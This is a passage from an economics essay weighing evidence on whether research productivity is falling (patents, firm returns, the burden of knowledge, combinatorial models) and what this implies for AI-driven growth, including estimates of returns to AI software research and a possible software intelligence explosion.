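Researchers' average ability stops falling once the share of people in research stops rising, so its decline should not be counted as ideas getting harder to find. Correcting for this makes Ekerdt and Wu's prediction for long-run growth 1.85 times as high. Dividing the β of 3.1 by 1.85 gives about 1.7, which raises φ from −2.1 to about −0.7.

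In an appendix to a later version of the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) add evidence from patents and test scores. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s earned about 43 percent fewer citations early in their careers than inventors who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Among survey participants, scientists and engineers from a younger generation scored lower on an aptitude test than those from an older generation, while other workers' scores showed no such shift.

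The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is uncertain. The surveys that follow people between jobs cover only the later decades, so the figure for 1960 depends on assumptions about how ability is distributed. Ekerdt and Wu also acknowledge that newer inventors may have less experience, or that a growing burden of knowledge may have made early experience less valuable. In the second case, some of the measured decline in ability would reflect ideas getting harder to find.

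### Scarce equipment

The idea production function includes people but not telescopes, laboratories or computers. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, add a stock of research capital and estimate the equation for the United States from 1968 to 2019, using patent applications to measure new ideas. They find that how efficiently researchers and capital together produce patents has fluctuated around a constant level. They think ideas have not become harder to find, but that finding them takes more sophisticated equipment, whose supply has not kept up.

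They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is between 0.7 and 0.8. This corresponds to a ρ between about −0.4 and −0.25, a much weaker bottleneck than ρ = −1. If researchers initially account for two thirds of research spending and equipment stays fixed, ten times as many researchers would produce 3.5 to 4 times as many ideas.

The evidence that equipment is scarce is weaker than the estimate suggests, because the measure of capital includes more than equipment. It is the sum of past investment in research and development from the national accounts, which covers the whole cost of research, including researchers' salaries. This stock grew by 3.4 percent a year, almost the same rate as inflation-adjusted research spending, which grew by 3.3 percent. Patent applications grew by 3.2 percent, so the data mainly show that patents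 kept pace with research spending.

Growiec and colleagues' conclusion also depends partly on what "harder to find" means. If the next discovery in physics takes a bigger particle collider than the last one, most people would say it is harder to find. The researchers accept this reading of their result. Their conclusion still matters in practice because governments and firms can build more equipment.

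### Patents and growth in American firms

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, study ideas per researcher and growth per idea separately. They matched patents to Census records of nearly all American private employers from 1977 to 2021. This greatly improves on earlier data, because patenting has moved to firms that most studies left out. Manufacturers received more than 70 percent of the matched patents in the 1970s but 30 percent in the 2010s. Publicly traded companies' share of all American patents fell from 63 to 55 percent.

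Fort and colleagues first found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose by about half, though they fell among publicly traded companies. Firms might be patenting more trivial inventions, so they also counted citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text is unlike that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Both also rose per dollar. They did not adjust for researchers' rising wages, which makes the finding more convincing because each dollar now buys less of a researcher's time.

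They then examined how a given firm's patenting changes when it spends more on research. In the late 1970s, 10 percent more research spending was associated with about 2.5 percent more patents, and by the 2010s with about 4.6 percent more. This is good evidence that additional research still produces patents. However, it is closer to an estimate of λ for a single firm than of φ, because the comparison removes the effect of a stock of ideas that all firms share.

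The effect of the shared stock should appear in a third test, which measures whether firms at a later date get fewer patents from the same research. Fort and colleagues ran 18 versions and found a clear, lasting decline in only two, but one of those two uses research spending, the most direct measure of effort. The test is also hard to interpret because it estimates how many patents a firm would get from one unit of research. When the effect of extra research changes over time, the trend in that estimate depends on the unit. Fort and colleagues found that the effect of extra research spending increased, by enough that switching from dollars to thousands of dollars would change the trend by a factor of more than 4.

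Finally, they found that a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years had 1.2 points faster growth in sales per worker in 1977–1982, and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. The link between patents and growth has therefore become stronger. But the part of growth that firms had in common, and that their patents, size and age did not explain, weakened after the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from other firms' ideas.

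### What patents can reveal about φ

Suppose 1,000 researchers produce 100 patents every year. If each patent improves technology by 0.02 percent, growth stays at 2 percent a year and φ is 1. If each patent instead adds a fixed amount, growth falls from 2 percent to 1 percent a year once technology has doubled, and φ is 0. Patents per researcher are constant in both cases, so a constant number implies φ = 1 only if every patent improves technology by the same percentage.

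Past growth makes it hard to defend the assumption that each patent brings the same proportional improvement. At the rate Growiec and colleagues report, patent applications rose about fivefold between 1968 and 2019. Under that assumption, the contribution of patented ideas to growth would also have risen fivefold. Growth slowed instead, so either the typical patent now brings a much smaller proportional improvement or something else held growth back enormously.

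We can also treat each patent as one unit of knowledge and calculate φ from their data. Patents per researcher rose by 1.1 percent a year while the stock of patents in force grew by 2.4 percent, which gives a φ of about 0.45. Using the effective number of researchers, as Bloom and colleagues define it, gives about 0.3. Both values lie between 0 and 1, which means that as knowledge grows, each researcher finds more new ideas but adds a smaller percentage to the stock.

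These values of φ are rough. Patents expire, so the stock of patents in force omits older knowledge that researchers still use. Growiec and colleagues also note that firms may have become more willing to patent their inventions, which would make φ look higher than it is.

Fort and colleagues' results are also consistent with a φ below 1. They estimate how much sales growth each firm's own patents predict, then add up these estimates for all patenting firms.

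| Five years from | Growth predicted by firms' own patents (percentage points) | Total sales growth of patenting firms (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1 | −5 |
| 1982 | 4 | 12 |
| 1987 | 2 | 27 |
| 1992 | 1 | 11 |
| 1997 | 4 | 15 |
| 2002 | 3 | 10 |
| 2007 | 2 | −6 |
| 2012 | 2 | 6 |

Patents contributed an average of 2 points to growth in the first four periods and 2.75 in the last four. Research spending nearly tripled over the whole span, so growth from patents per dollar of research fell, even though patents per dollar rose and the link between patents and growth strengthened. Fort and colleagues explain that their estimates concern the number of new patents, while growth depends on how fast the stock of patents grows. Some of this difference is unavoidable in data on firms, since a company's second patent doubles its stock and its hundredth adds about 1 percent. But the national figures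 show a similar pattern, with new patents rising by 0.8 percent a year relative to patents in force while the number of researchers rose by 2.1 percent.

The study's data also begin in 1977, after most of the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured, which limits what it can explain. The growth that firms had in common was about the same at the end of the period as at the start. Changes in this shared growth can help explain why overall growth slowed after the 1990s, but not why nearly tripling research since 1977 has failed to speed it up.

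Fort and colleagues have made a strong case that φ is not far below 0 for patented inventions since the late 1970s, but they have not shown that it is 1.

### Rising returns to companies

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, estimate how much research raises productivity in American factories, without using patents. In 1977–1991, a firm that did twice as much research as another in the same industry had about 0.7 percent higher total factor productivity the following year. By 2008–2018, the difference was 1.3 percent. They found the same trend when they used only differences in research spending predicted by tax credits, which makes it less likely that the trend arose only because productive firms spend more on research. The yearly return on an extra dollar of accumulated research rose from 8.8 to 23.5 percent, assuming that research loses 15 percent of its value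 each year.

They also argue that if research productivity were really falling by 8 to 10 percent a year, as Bloom and colleagues found for firms, managers should have noticed and cut back on research, but managers have increased it instead.

However, managers care about profit per researcher, while Bloom and colleagues measure proportional improvement per researcher. Reducing costs by 1 percent saves $1 million a year for a firm with costs of $100 million, and $10 million for a firm with costs of $1 billion. The larger firm can therefore afford ten times as many researchers to achieve the same 1 percent reduction. If it employed that many, its research productivity would be a tenth as high, but its profit per researcher would be the same.

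The rising returns also need explaining, because firms should keep expanding research until an extra dollar spent earns just enough to cover its cost. Ando and colleagues consider the price of research, interest rates, the cost of adjusting research budgets, and employers' power to hold down researchers' pay. None of these changed in a way that could explain the increase. The remaining explanation is that products become obsolete faster, so firms demand a higher return because rivals will soon overtake whatever they develop. For example, VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, came out in 1979 and faced more than 18 rivals before Lotus took over the market in 1983.

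This explanation was reached by elimination, so it depends on the list of alternatives being complete, but Ando and colleagues also support it with evidence that firms increasingly cut their own research when rivals do more. If they are right, a company's return on research is a poor measure of the economy's return. A firm can earn a great deal from a slightly better product by taking its rival's customers. Returns to individual firms could double while each researcher contributes less and less to overall growth, so the finding is compatible with almost any φ.

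### What each explanation would mean for AI

The effect of a tenfold rise in research effort on growth depends heavily on why research productivity is falling. In the earlier example, growth starts at 1 percent a year, and AI then multiplies the number of researchers by ten.

| Why research productivity fell | Growth at first | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas got harder to find (φ = −2.1) | 10% | Growth fades, leaving technology 2.1 times as high |
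| Partly because researchers became less able (φ = −0.7) | 10% | Growth fades more slowly, leaving technology about 4 times as high |
| Firms organised research worse (φ = 1, with θ falling) | 10% | Growth stays high if research management stops getting worse |
| Equipment was scarce | 3.5–4% | Depends on φ and on how fast the economy builds equipment |
| Klüppel and Knott's estimates are literally right (λ = −0.1) | 0.8% | Growth creeps up, because φ is above 1 |

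Each row gives a possible explanation for why research effort rose but growth did not, yet the predictions range from a lasting boom to a slight slowdown. It is therefore unsafe to extrapolate the past decline in research productivity to AI without knowing what caused it.

I think the second row has the best support. The fall in average ability has a plausible mechanism and some direct evidence. Bad management is hard to measure or rule out, but it would have to have worsened for 80 years to explain the whole decline. Much of the equipment AI researchers need is computing power, which has grown far faster than other research capital, although experiments in biology or materials science would still need laboratories.

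### Plenty of ideas and little growth

The remaining possibility is that research still works well but the economy has become worse at using its results. An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that ideas may just be harder to sell. In its example, plant breeders keep developing better seeds, but farmers don't buy them because they haven't heard of them or consider them too risky. Crop yields would stagnate, and an economist who measured ideas by yields would wrongly conclude that the breeders had run out of ideas.

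Computer chips are a good test of whether poor adoption explains falling research productivity, because the number of transistors on a chip measures what engineers achieved, regardless of how widely the chip was adopted. Research productivity for chips still fell by a factor of 18. Poor adoption cannot explain that fall, though it may matter more for crop yields or economy-wide TFP.

The evidence that markets have become less efficient is also mixed. Asterisk cites work by Decker and colleagues, who found that firms' productivity has grown as fast as before on average, but that less productive firms have gained market share. But Growiec and colleagues cite Baqaee and Farhi, who found that shifts in market share improved efficiency and accounted for about half of American TFP growth between 1997 and 2015. If Baqaee and Farhi are right, new ideas produced only about half of measured TFP growth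 in those years, and research productivity fell even further than Bloom and colleagues estimated.

An earlier draft of the study by Fort and colleagues found that the stock market value of the average patent had fallen. Asterisk interprets this as a sign that markets reward innovation less, but it could equally mean that the average patent contains less innovation.

Nathan Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, applies their findings to AI with the economist Adam Ozimek in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. They consider the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI will provide "a country of geniuses". Adding millions of geniuses is the right remedy if a shortage of ideas limits growth, but if the limits lie elsewhere, growth might still lag even if the geniuses produced plenty of ideas. Goldschlag and Ozimek suggest several other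 limits: new ideas spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, a slower-growing workforce means fewer start-ups, and large companies use regulation and political connections to keep competitors out. They don't deny that ideas from AI could raise growth, or that AI could raise it in other ways, such as by making some goods and services cheaper.

This is a good reason to expect delays. It is a weaker reason to expect AI research to have little effect, because Fort and colleagues found that a firm's patents are associated with at least as much growth as they were in 1977. Their equation subtracts the drag on growth from what patents contribute, rather than reducing the value of each patent. On this equation, ten times as many ideas would still bring much more growth.

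That reasoning fails if firms grow mainly at each other's expense. When one company's new drug or program replaces another's, the winner's growth is linked to its patent, while the loser's decline becomes part of the general slowdown. Ando and colleagues find evidence of growing rivalry, so this is a serious possibility. AI researchers working for competing firms might then make products obsolete faster while adding much less to total output than each firm's results suggest.

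## Why ideas get harder to find, and whether AI changes that

An estimate of φ well below 1 for human researchers, whether −2.1 or −0.7, applies to machines only if whatever made ideas harder for people to find also affects machines. If good ideas are running out, machines will face the same shortage. But if ideas are harder to find because people need ever longer to learn what their predecessors knew, machines may not have the problem at all.

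Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing. AI may solve a problem with the fishermen, who stand for researchers, but it "would not change what is in the pond", meaning the ideas available to discover.

### Good draws become rarer

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) tried to explain why American patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant for four decades while research employment grew sixfold. In the model, researchers try new production techniques at random, and a technique is a breakthrough only if it beats the best one so far.

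In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), Charles Jones compares finding new ideas to setting temperature records. After 100 days of measurements, the chance that the next day will be the hottest yet is about 1 in 100, and after 10,000 days it is about 1 in 10,000, whatever the climate. Similarly, a researcher who follows 10,000 earlier attempts has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a breakthrough. Breakthroughs therefore keep coming at a steady pace only if the number of attempts per year grows in proportion to the total so far.

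The size of each breakthrough depends on how quickly very good techniques thin out. Kortum assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the share of techniques better than x falls in proportion to x^−β. At β = 1, techniques that are twice as good are half as common. At β = 3.1 they are less than an eighth as common. After K attempts the best technique has a productivity of roughly K^(1/β), so reaching technology level A takes about A^β attempts. If researchers make S attempts a year, it follows that

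new technology per year = (1/β) × S × A^(1−β)

This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = 1 − β. In Kortum's model, then, how hard ideas are to find depends on the distribution of possible ideas that researchers draw from. At β = 3.1, doubling the level of technology requires raising the total number of attempts to 8.6 times the number made so far.

AI can increase the number of attempts but can't change β, so a hundredfold increase in total attempts would make the best technique only about 4.4 times as good. An AI system that reliably rejects the worst 99 percent of candidates before anyone tests them has the same effect as making a hundred times as many attempts. φ would rise only if the screening kept improving as knowledge accumulated.

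Nobody has observed the distribution of undiscovered techniques, so the Pareto assumption is hard to check. If very good techniques thin out faster, as in an exponential distribution, each doubling of the level of technology requires squaring the number of attempts, from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion. A φ estimated from the past would then make future research look easier than it will be, whether people or machines do it.

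### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones (2008) points out in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that as knowledge grows, people have more to learn before they can add to it. Inventors can study for longer, which leaves them fewer years to invent, or they can specialise more narrowly, which makes them depend on others. For example, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the architecture of the microprocessor but needed Federico Faggin to turn it into a working chip.

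Benjamin Jones looked for both responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technological categories. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Inventors working alone became about 6 percent less likely per decade to switch fields between consecutive patents. The evidence on age is the weakest because it comes from a public-records website that had birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors searched for, and that quarter was not a random sample.

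Fields differ in a similar way. Benjamin Jones measured the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. In fields where this count was higher, inventors worked in bigger teams and switched fields less. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Yet the average age at first patent was about 29 in almost every field. Jones proposes that this is because people choose their field partly by what it pays. Few would enter a field that took years longer to learn and paid no better, so people in fields with more to learn master a narrower part instead.

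Teams can grow for other reasons, such as cheaper communication. But fishing out would not by itself make inventors specialise, so the full pattern is good evidence that the burden of knowledge exists. The pattern doesn't show how much of the fall in research productivity the burden explains. In Benjamin Jones's model, the burden slows growth in the same way as fishing out, and an estimate of φ from growth and research effort combines the two effects.

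The distinction matters for AI because the burden comes from the limits of human learning. Aghion and colleagues suggest that it may not restrain an AI system that can take in a much greater share of existing knowledge. A company can also train a system once and copy it, whereas every human researcher has to learn from scratch. The table shows how much of the β of 3.1 would remain if AI escaped the burden completely. The third column repeats the earlier example of a tenfold rise in research effort. The last column applies the earlier condition for explosive growth, which requires φ above −0.67 when all research is automated and the labour share is 0.6.

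| Share of β due to the burden | φ for AI research | Long-run gain from a tenfold rise in effort | Explosive growth if AI does all research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.1 | 2.1 times | No |
| A quarter | −1.3 | 2.7 times | No |
| Half | −0.55 | 4.4 times | Yes |
| Three quarters | 0.2 | 19 times | Yes |

The answer changes when the burden accounts for about 46 percent of β. No one has estimated the burden's actual share, which could well be above or below that. AI may also escape only part of the burden, because people still need to understand the field as long as they choose the problems and judge the results.

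Newer evidence suggests that the burden also affects how far discoveries spread. Berkes and Gaetani (2026), in *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, traced new concepts through biomedical papers in PubMed and measured how much the papers that adopted a concept differed from those that introduced it. Concepts from 2009 spread about half a standard deviation less widely than concepts from 1980. Over the same period, the scientists introducing concepts became more specialised and described them in more technical language. Concepts described in more common words spread further.

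Berkes and Gaetani argue that plain language helps outsiders but is less precise, and that more precision is lost as ideas build on more prior work. Scientists therefore write for their closest colleagues. This could partly explain why research productivity is falling, since a discovery is worth less if fewer fields use it. AI might help, even if it never made a discovery, by explaining results from one field to researchers in another. This is an inference, because the study follows concepts introduced long before such tools existed.

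### More combinations than anyone can evaluate

Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) argues that new ideas are often combinations of old ones, so possible ideas accumulate faster than anyone can develop them. Gutenberg's printing press, for instance, combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. Ten ingredients, each of which can be used or left out, give 1,024 combinations. Twenty give more than a million, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones.

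Most combinations are worthless. When Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream".

Charles Jones combines Weitzman's idea with Kortum's, which makes evaluating many combinations look much less useful than it does in Weitzman's account alone. That account looks like the most hopeful one for AI because computers are good at evaluating large numbers of candidates. In Jones's model, each combination is a random draw, and the chance of exceeding a given quality falls exponentially as that quality rises. The best combination therefore improves only with the logarithm of the number evaluated. Since N ingredients give 2^N combinations, evaluating all of them raises technology only in proportion to N.

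Suppose researchers know the value of every combination of 1,000 ingredients, and AI then evaluates a million times as many combinations. A million is about 2^20, so this is equivalent to adding 20 ingredients, which improves technology by 2 percent. Nobody could test 2^1000 combinations one at a time, so the model makes sense only if researchers can judge whole families of combinations together. For example, a chemist who knows that a class of compounds is unstable can rule out all of them at once. AI would have to speed up that kind of understanding to make a large difference.

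The two models also predict different trends in the number of breakthroughs. In Kortum's, each breakthrough brings a large proportional gain, so a constant number per year is enough for steady growth, whereas in Charles Jones's, breakthroughs are small and growth requires ever more of them. Patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all become much more numerous, which Jones takes as support for his combinatorial model, though the support is modest because firms may simply have become more willing to patent.

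### Models in which AI changes the spillover

The accounts so far treat AI as a faster or less burdened researcher. Some economists have also modelled how AI might change the way existing knowledge leads to new ideas. They reach very different conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about what AI does.

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) derives the idea production function from combinations of existing knowledge. Each researcher can draw on A^φ pieces of knowledge from a stock of A. If A is 100 and φ is 0.5, that is 10 pieces. If AI-based search tools raise φ to 0.6, each researcher can draw on about 16. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, this increase in φ raises long-run growth from 2 to 2.5 percent.

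The permanent gain in growth depends on how search tools enter the equation. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the tools raise the exponent, φ, so the benefit grows with the literature. A tool that let researchers find twice as many relevant papers, whatever the size of the literature, would double the flow of ideas without changing φ. It would raise the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

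Agrawal and colleagues use a second parameter to measure the ability to predict which combinations of knowledge are valuable. When it is zero, discoveries increase only in proportion to the knowledge a researcher can reach. When it is even slightly above zero and stays there, discoveries eventually increase exponentially with that knowledge, and growth rises without limit. They assume that AI raises the parameter but that the growing complexity of the search always pushes it back to zero, an assumption they find appealing partly because it keeps growth from becoming infinite. Their conclusion that better prediction speeds up growth only temporarily therefore depends on an assumption that has no evidence behind it yet.

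AI might also weaken the spillover. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes AI condensing existing knowledge and people using what remains to create something new. Too much material overwhelms them, but with too little they miss unexpected connections. For example, engineers first cut grooves into runways for the space shuttle, and others later used the same patterns to make highways safer. A specialised AI tool might have discarded that information as irrelevant to roads. Over a middle range, which Mi and colleagues call the AI trap, faster progress in AI makes each researcher less productive.

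Despite the trap, faster AI progress still raises long-run growth in the model, because society moves enough people into research to make up for researchers' lower productivity. The trap also depends on the strong assumptions that only the human brain can create new ideas and that the amount of knowledge reaching it is the total stock divided by the level of AI. The second assumption means that better AI always passes on less of a given stock and never gets better at choosing what to keep.

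Bao, Yang and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Knowledge Spillovers, and Growth*, make nearly the opposite assumption. They divide knowledge into a part people can use and a part only AI can process, and assume AI can turn the second part into new ideas with almost no human help. Their example is GNoME, an AI system that generated 2.2 million new materials, which they say would have taken people about 800 years. In their model, AI strengthens the spillover and raises growth. But new ideas always rise in proportion to existing knowledge (Romer's φ = 1), so the model can't show whether AI would overcome a φ of −2.1.

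### Which ideas researchers look for

AI can also affect discovery by changing which questions people think are worth asking. Gans's *Growth in AI Knowledge* (2025) assumes that AI fills in gaps between things already known. If AI can span only small gaps, researchers do better by adding results close to existing ones, where AI can use them. If it can span wide gaps, a discovery far from existing knowledge becomes more valuable, because AI can fill in much of what lies between. Gans concludes that AI that can span wide gaps encourages novel research and speeds long-run growth.

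Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, describe the effect on growth in Gans's work less favourably, saying that highly capable AI can slow growth because exploratory research leaves knowledge more thinly spread. Their own model adds competition, and firms choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often but bring larger gains when they succeed. In one example of a distant combination, scientists used existing algorithms to sharpen blurred images from the Hubble Space Telescope, and doctors later used the same algorithms in early screening for disease.

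AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, which encourages firms to try. But AI also helps their rivals replace successful products sooner. As AI takes over more research tasks, firms may therefore become more ambitious at first and then turn to smaller improvements.

Growth can still rise if AI makes discoveries more frequent but smaller. Suppose an industry makes one discovery every five years that raises its knowledge by 10 percent, so its knowledge grows by about 1.9 percent a year on average. If AI doubles the number of discoveries but each raises knowledge by only 6 percent, growth rises to 2.3 percent a year.

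The turn towards smaller improvements depends on the assumption that a distant discovery opens up more opportunities for rivals. Bazzichi and colleagues show that if all discoveries opened up the same opportunities, firms would always become more ambitious as AI took over more tasks. The argument also applies mainly to companies that rely on temporary monopolies for their profits, since university scientists face different incentives.

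### What happens to the range of topics

The evidence on whether AI narrows science is mixed. Hao and colleagues (2026), as reported by Bazzichi and colleagues, studied scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. They found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics shrank by 4.63 percent. One explanation is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so researchers crowd into the same well-studied areas.

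The threefold difference probably overstates the effect of AI, since productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner. The narrowing of topics is small by comparison, and it doesn't measure φ. If more researchers pursue the same questions, the immediate effect is more duplication, which lowers λ. The narrowing would lower φ only if the neglected topics mattered for later discoveries.

Hill and Stein (2026), whose work Bazzichi and colleagues also describe, found a case where AI spread researchers' attention more widely. AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, supplied structures for many proteins that had none. Basic research on those proteins then increased relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. The two findings are compatible because researchers go where the data are, and AlphaFold2 produced data on proteins that had lacked it.

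Both studies mostly concern specialised tools and earlier language models. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) cites a February and March 2026 survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, 20 percent of whom regularly used AI agents that write code. Most of that use began after late December 2025, so data ending in 2025 reflect little of its effect.

Benjamin Jones's measures could show whether the newer systems lift the burden of knowledge. If the burden fell, researchers would make their first discoveries younger, change fields more often and work in smaller teams. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through December 2025 and found no detectable effect of AI on the number of authors per paper. Fourie's model predicts that teams in the most exposed fields, such as algebra, will start to shrink around 2028 if adoption becomes nearly complete. Smaller teams alone would be ambiguous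 evidence, because teams may also shrink when AI replaces assistants. More frequent changes of field would be better evidence that AI has made it easier to learn what others know.

### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence so far of what AI research can do. In January 2026, an AI system called Aristotle resolved Erdős problem #728, one of the many questions the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. It wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By the end of June, according to Fourie, a public list of Erdős problems recorded dozens that AI had fully resolved. These results are hard to reconcile with the assumption that AI can only filter knowledge for people to use.

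It is much weaker evidence about φ. If λ is 1 and AI multiplies research effort by a hundred, the flow of results at first rises a hundredfold whatever the value of φ. The solution of a far more famous problem would be ambiguous for the same reason. A burst may also come from problems that few people had seriously tried (a barely fished pond, in Kortum's terms) or that happen to suit machines.

The two explanations imply different changes in research productivity. Once the stock of relevant theorems has doubled, the same amount of computation should yield 1.4 times as many new results if φ = 0.5, but less than a quarter as many if φ = −2.1. Results per unit of computation are therefore more informative than the number of results. This measure has to include computation spent on failed attempts and compare problems of similar importance. It can't rely on a fixed list of problems, because the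 easier ones are solved first, so measured productivity can fall even if mathematics as a whole is becoming easier.

Better AI would also confound the comparison, since it could raise results per unit of computation. But AI allows an experiment that nobody can run on people. Researchers could keep an old system unchanged and give it the same new problems and the same budget twice, once with the theorems available in January and once with those available in December. The difference in results would measure how much a year of new knowledge helps a researcher of constant ability. To find the net spillover, they would also need to know how much harder the remaining problems had become. Computer-checked proofs make this test practical because they leave little doubt about which results are correct.

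Even a high φ in mathematics might not carry over to other fields. Fourie used 120 article summaries from each of 30 fields to score how much physical work their research requires, from 0 (theory, simulation or existing data) to 1 (laboratory, clinical or field work). Only algebra and theoretical computer science scored 0, while organic chemistry scored above 0.9.

As a rough guide, suppose the score is the share of research tasks that machines can't do, and that the strength of bottlenecks is ρ = −1. With unlimited machines for the other tasks, a field that scores 0.5 could at most quadruple its effective research effort. A field that scores 0.9 could raise it by only about a quarter, while algebra would have no such limit.

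The scores can fall, since robots may take over some physical work and predictions can replace some experiments, as AlphaFold2's did for many protein structures. But mathematics is at one extreme of the scale, and most of the technology that raises living standards has to work in the physical world.

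## Returns to research in AI software

Researchers can do almost all of their work on AI software at a computer. Unlike a new theorem in mathematics, a better algorithm can also increase the number of researchers, by letting the same chips run more automated ones. If AI could do all the research, software progress might speed itself up without new chips, new factories or a richer economy to pay for them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies can use improved software almost immediately, while better hardware takes years to manufacture. Because software progress depends on so little besides research, it is the clearest test of whether returns to research are high enough for progress to sustain itself.

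### The threshold when chips are fixed

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. If A doubles, a company can run twice as many copies of an automated researcher on the same chips. Research effort S is then proportional to A, and the growth equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^λ / A^β = constant × A^(λ − β)

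Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, meaning the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. When λ = 1, this requires only that φ is above 0.

Each time cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency and the number of automated researchers both rise by a factor of 2^r. At r = 2, the number of researchers quadruples, which is more than enough to make the next doubling of effort come sooner. At r = 0.5, the number rises by only 41 percent, and progress slows. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used this kind of reasoning to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

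### Estimating r

If efficiency grows at a steady rate, λ times the growth of research effort equals β times the growth of efficiency. Therefore

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) illustrates the calculation of r with figures for OpenAI since late 2022. The efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year, a continuous growth rate of 1.1. OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.85. If staff were the only input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3.

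But AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and OpenAI's spending on it grew 3.7-fold a year, a rate of 1.3. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of the cost of research. Total research effort then grew at 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85, or 1.15, and r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. Counting computing power as an input moves the estimate from above the threshold to just below it.

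Dividing one growth rate by the other can also mislead if past progress was faster than research could sustain. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found an example in Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its ratings from 2013 to 2024 into gains in efficiency, and measured research effort by the number of tests its developers' shared platform completed each day. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so dividing the two gives an r of 2.4. But when they fitted the whole equation to the detailed data, including a jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network, they got λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83. With those values, 23 percent more testing each year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year.

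Computer chess has unusually good data. Erdil and colleagues found statistically significant evidence that more testing led to faster progress, whereas the same kind of analysis for American TFP could not rule out that research effort had no effect. However, the number of tests measures computing power more than thinking, so the chess estimate is weak evidence about the effect of adding researchers without adding computers.

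For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, which they combined with broad starting assumptions centred on r = 1. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in each field. Ho and Whitfill later did a similar calculation using the number of papers instead.

| Software | Source | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
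| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic-problem solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

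The range for chess is a 95 percent interval, and the others are 90 percent intervals. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only two of the ranges exclude values below 1. The one for logic-problem solvers is based on especially little evidence. According to a paper on these programs, better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, so Erdil and colleagues assumed that efficiency had doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law.

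Paper counts also leave out ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, use a technique called residual connections that owes much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think research outside the AI companies has probably grown more slowly than research inside them. If so, counting both would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r above their OpenAI figure.

### How fast progress would accelerate

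Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if AI did all the research and nothing else limited progress. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates across three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate of efficiency, A, is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about nine doublings, or roughly 17 months.

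The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the pace depends on the difference between λ and β, which is much harder to estimate from the data. A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but each doubling would take 87 percent as long as the one before. The tenfold speed-up would then take about 32 months.

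### Scarce computing power for experiments

All these estimates come from a period when computing power grew rapidly. If the number of chips is fixed, better software can supply more automated researchers, but they may have to share the same computers for experiments.

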